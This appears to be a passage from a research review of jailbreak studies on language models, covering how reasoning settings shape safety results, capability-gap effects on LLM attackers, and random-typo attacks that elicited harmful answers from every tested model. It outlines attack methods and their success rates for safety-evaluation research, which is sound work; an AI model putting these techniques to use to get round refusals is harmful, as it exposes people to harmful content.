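Published safety results may not show the effect of reasoning. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens there, and capability evaluations at the highest. The two sets of results therefore describe the same model under different conditions. To isolate the effect of reasoning on sensitivity, researchers would need to give one model the same plain and perturbed requests at several reasoning settings.

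### More capable targets and random noise

Panfilov and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that more capable models are harder to persuade to answer harmful requests. They used language models to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairings. Each attacker tried to get harmful answers to 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured the capability of both attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

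Attack success depended most on the gap in capability between attacker and target. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. The highest success rate achieved by any attacker fell gradually as targets approached that score, and steeply once they passed it. For each target, the researchers converted both the attack success rate and the capability scores to log-odds and fitted a straight line. On the original scale, this gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. The researchers predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

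Capability may partly be a proxy for safety training in these results. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure how much computation developers spent on safety training, but developers do not publish this. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. Later Llama models did not have this advantage.

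In these attacks, an attacker model has to devise a persuasive approach and adjust it when the target refuses, so a target that understands more than the attacker can recognize the attempt. A program that inserts random typos uses no such strategy. In the text experiment by Hughes and colleagues, a program of this kind got harmful answers to about half the requests or more from every model, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. The program has no capability in the sense that MMLU-Pro measures, so if the capability gap governed its success, it should have failed against almost any modern model.

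Llama 3 8B's resistance to capable attackers evidently did not prevent it from failing under persistent noise. It was one of the four Llama models that were unusually robust against those attackers, but it eventually answered nearly every request in the noise experiment. The comparison is loose because the noise experiment made up to 400 times as many attempts, and the two studies may have used slightly different releases of the model.

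A more capable generation might resist noise better for other reasons, such as safety training that ties refusals more closely to a request's meaning. The size of the capability gap cannot show whether this has happened. Results over thousands of noisy attempts depend on how many requests have a success rate very close to zero. OpenAI already tests successive models over growing numbers of attempts without production classifiers. That test would measure the change in sensitivity directly if it used random typos instead of adaptive attackers and added an equal number of unaltered requests.
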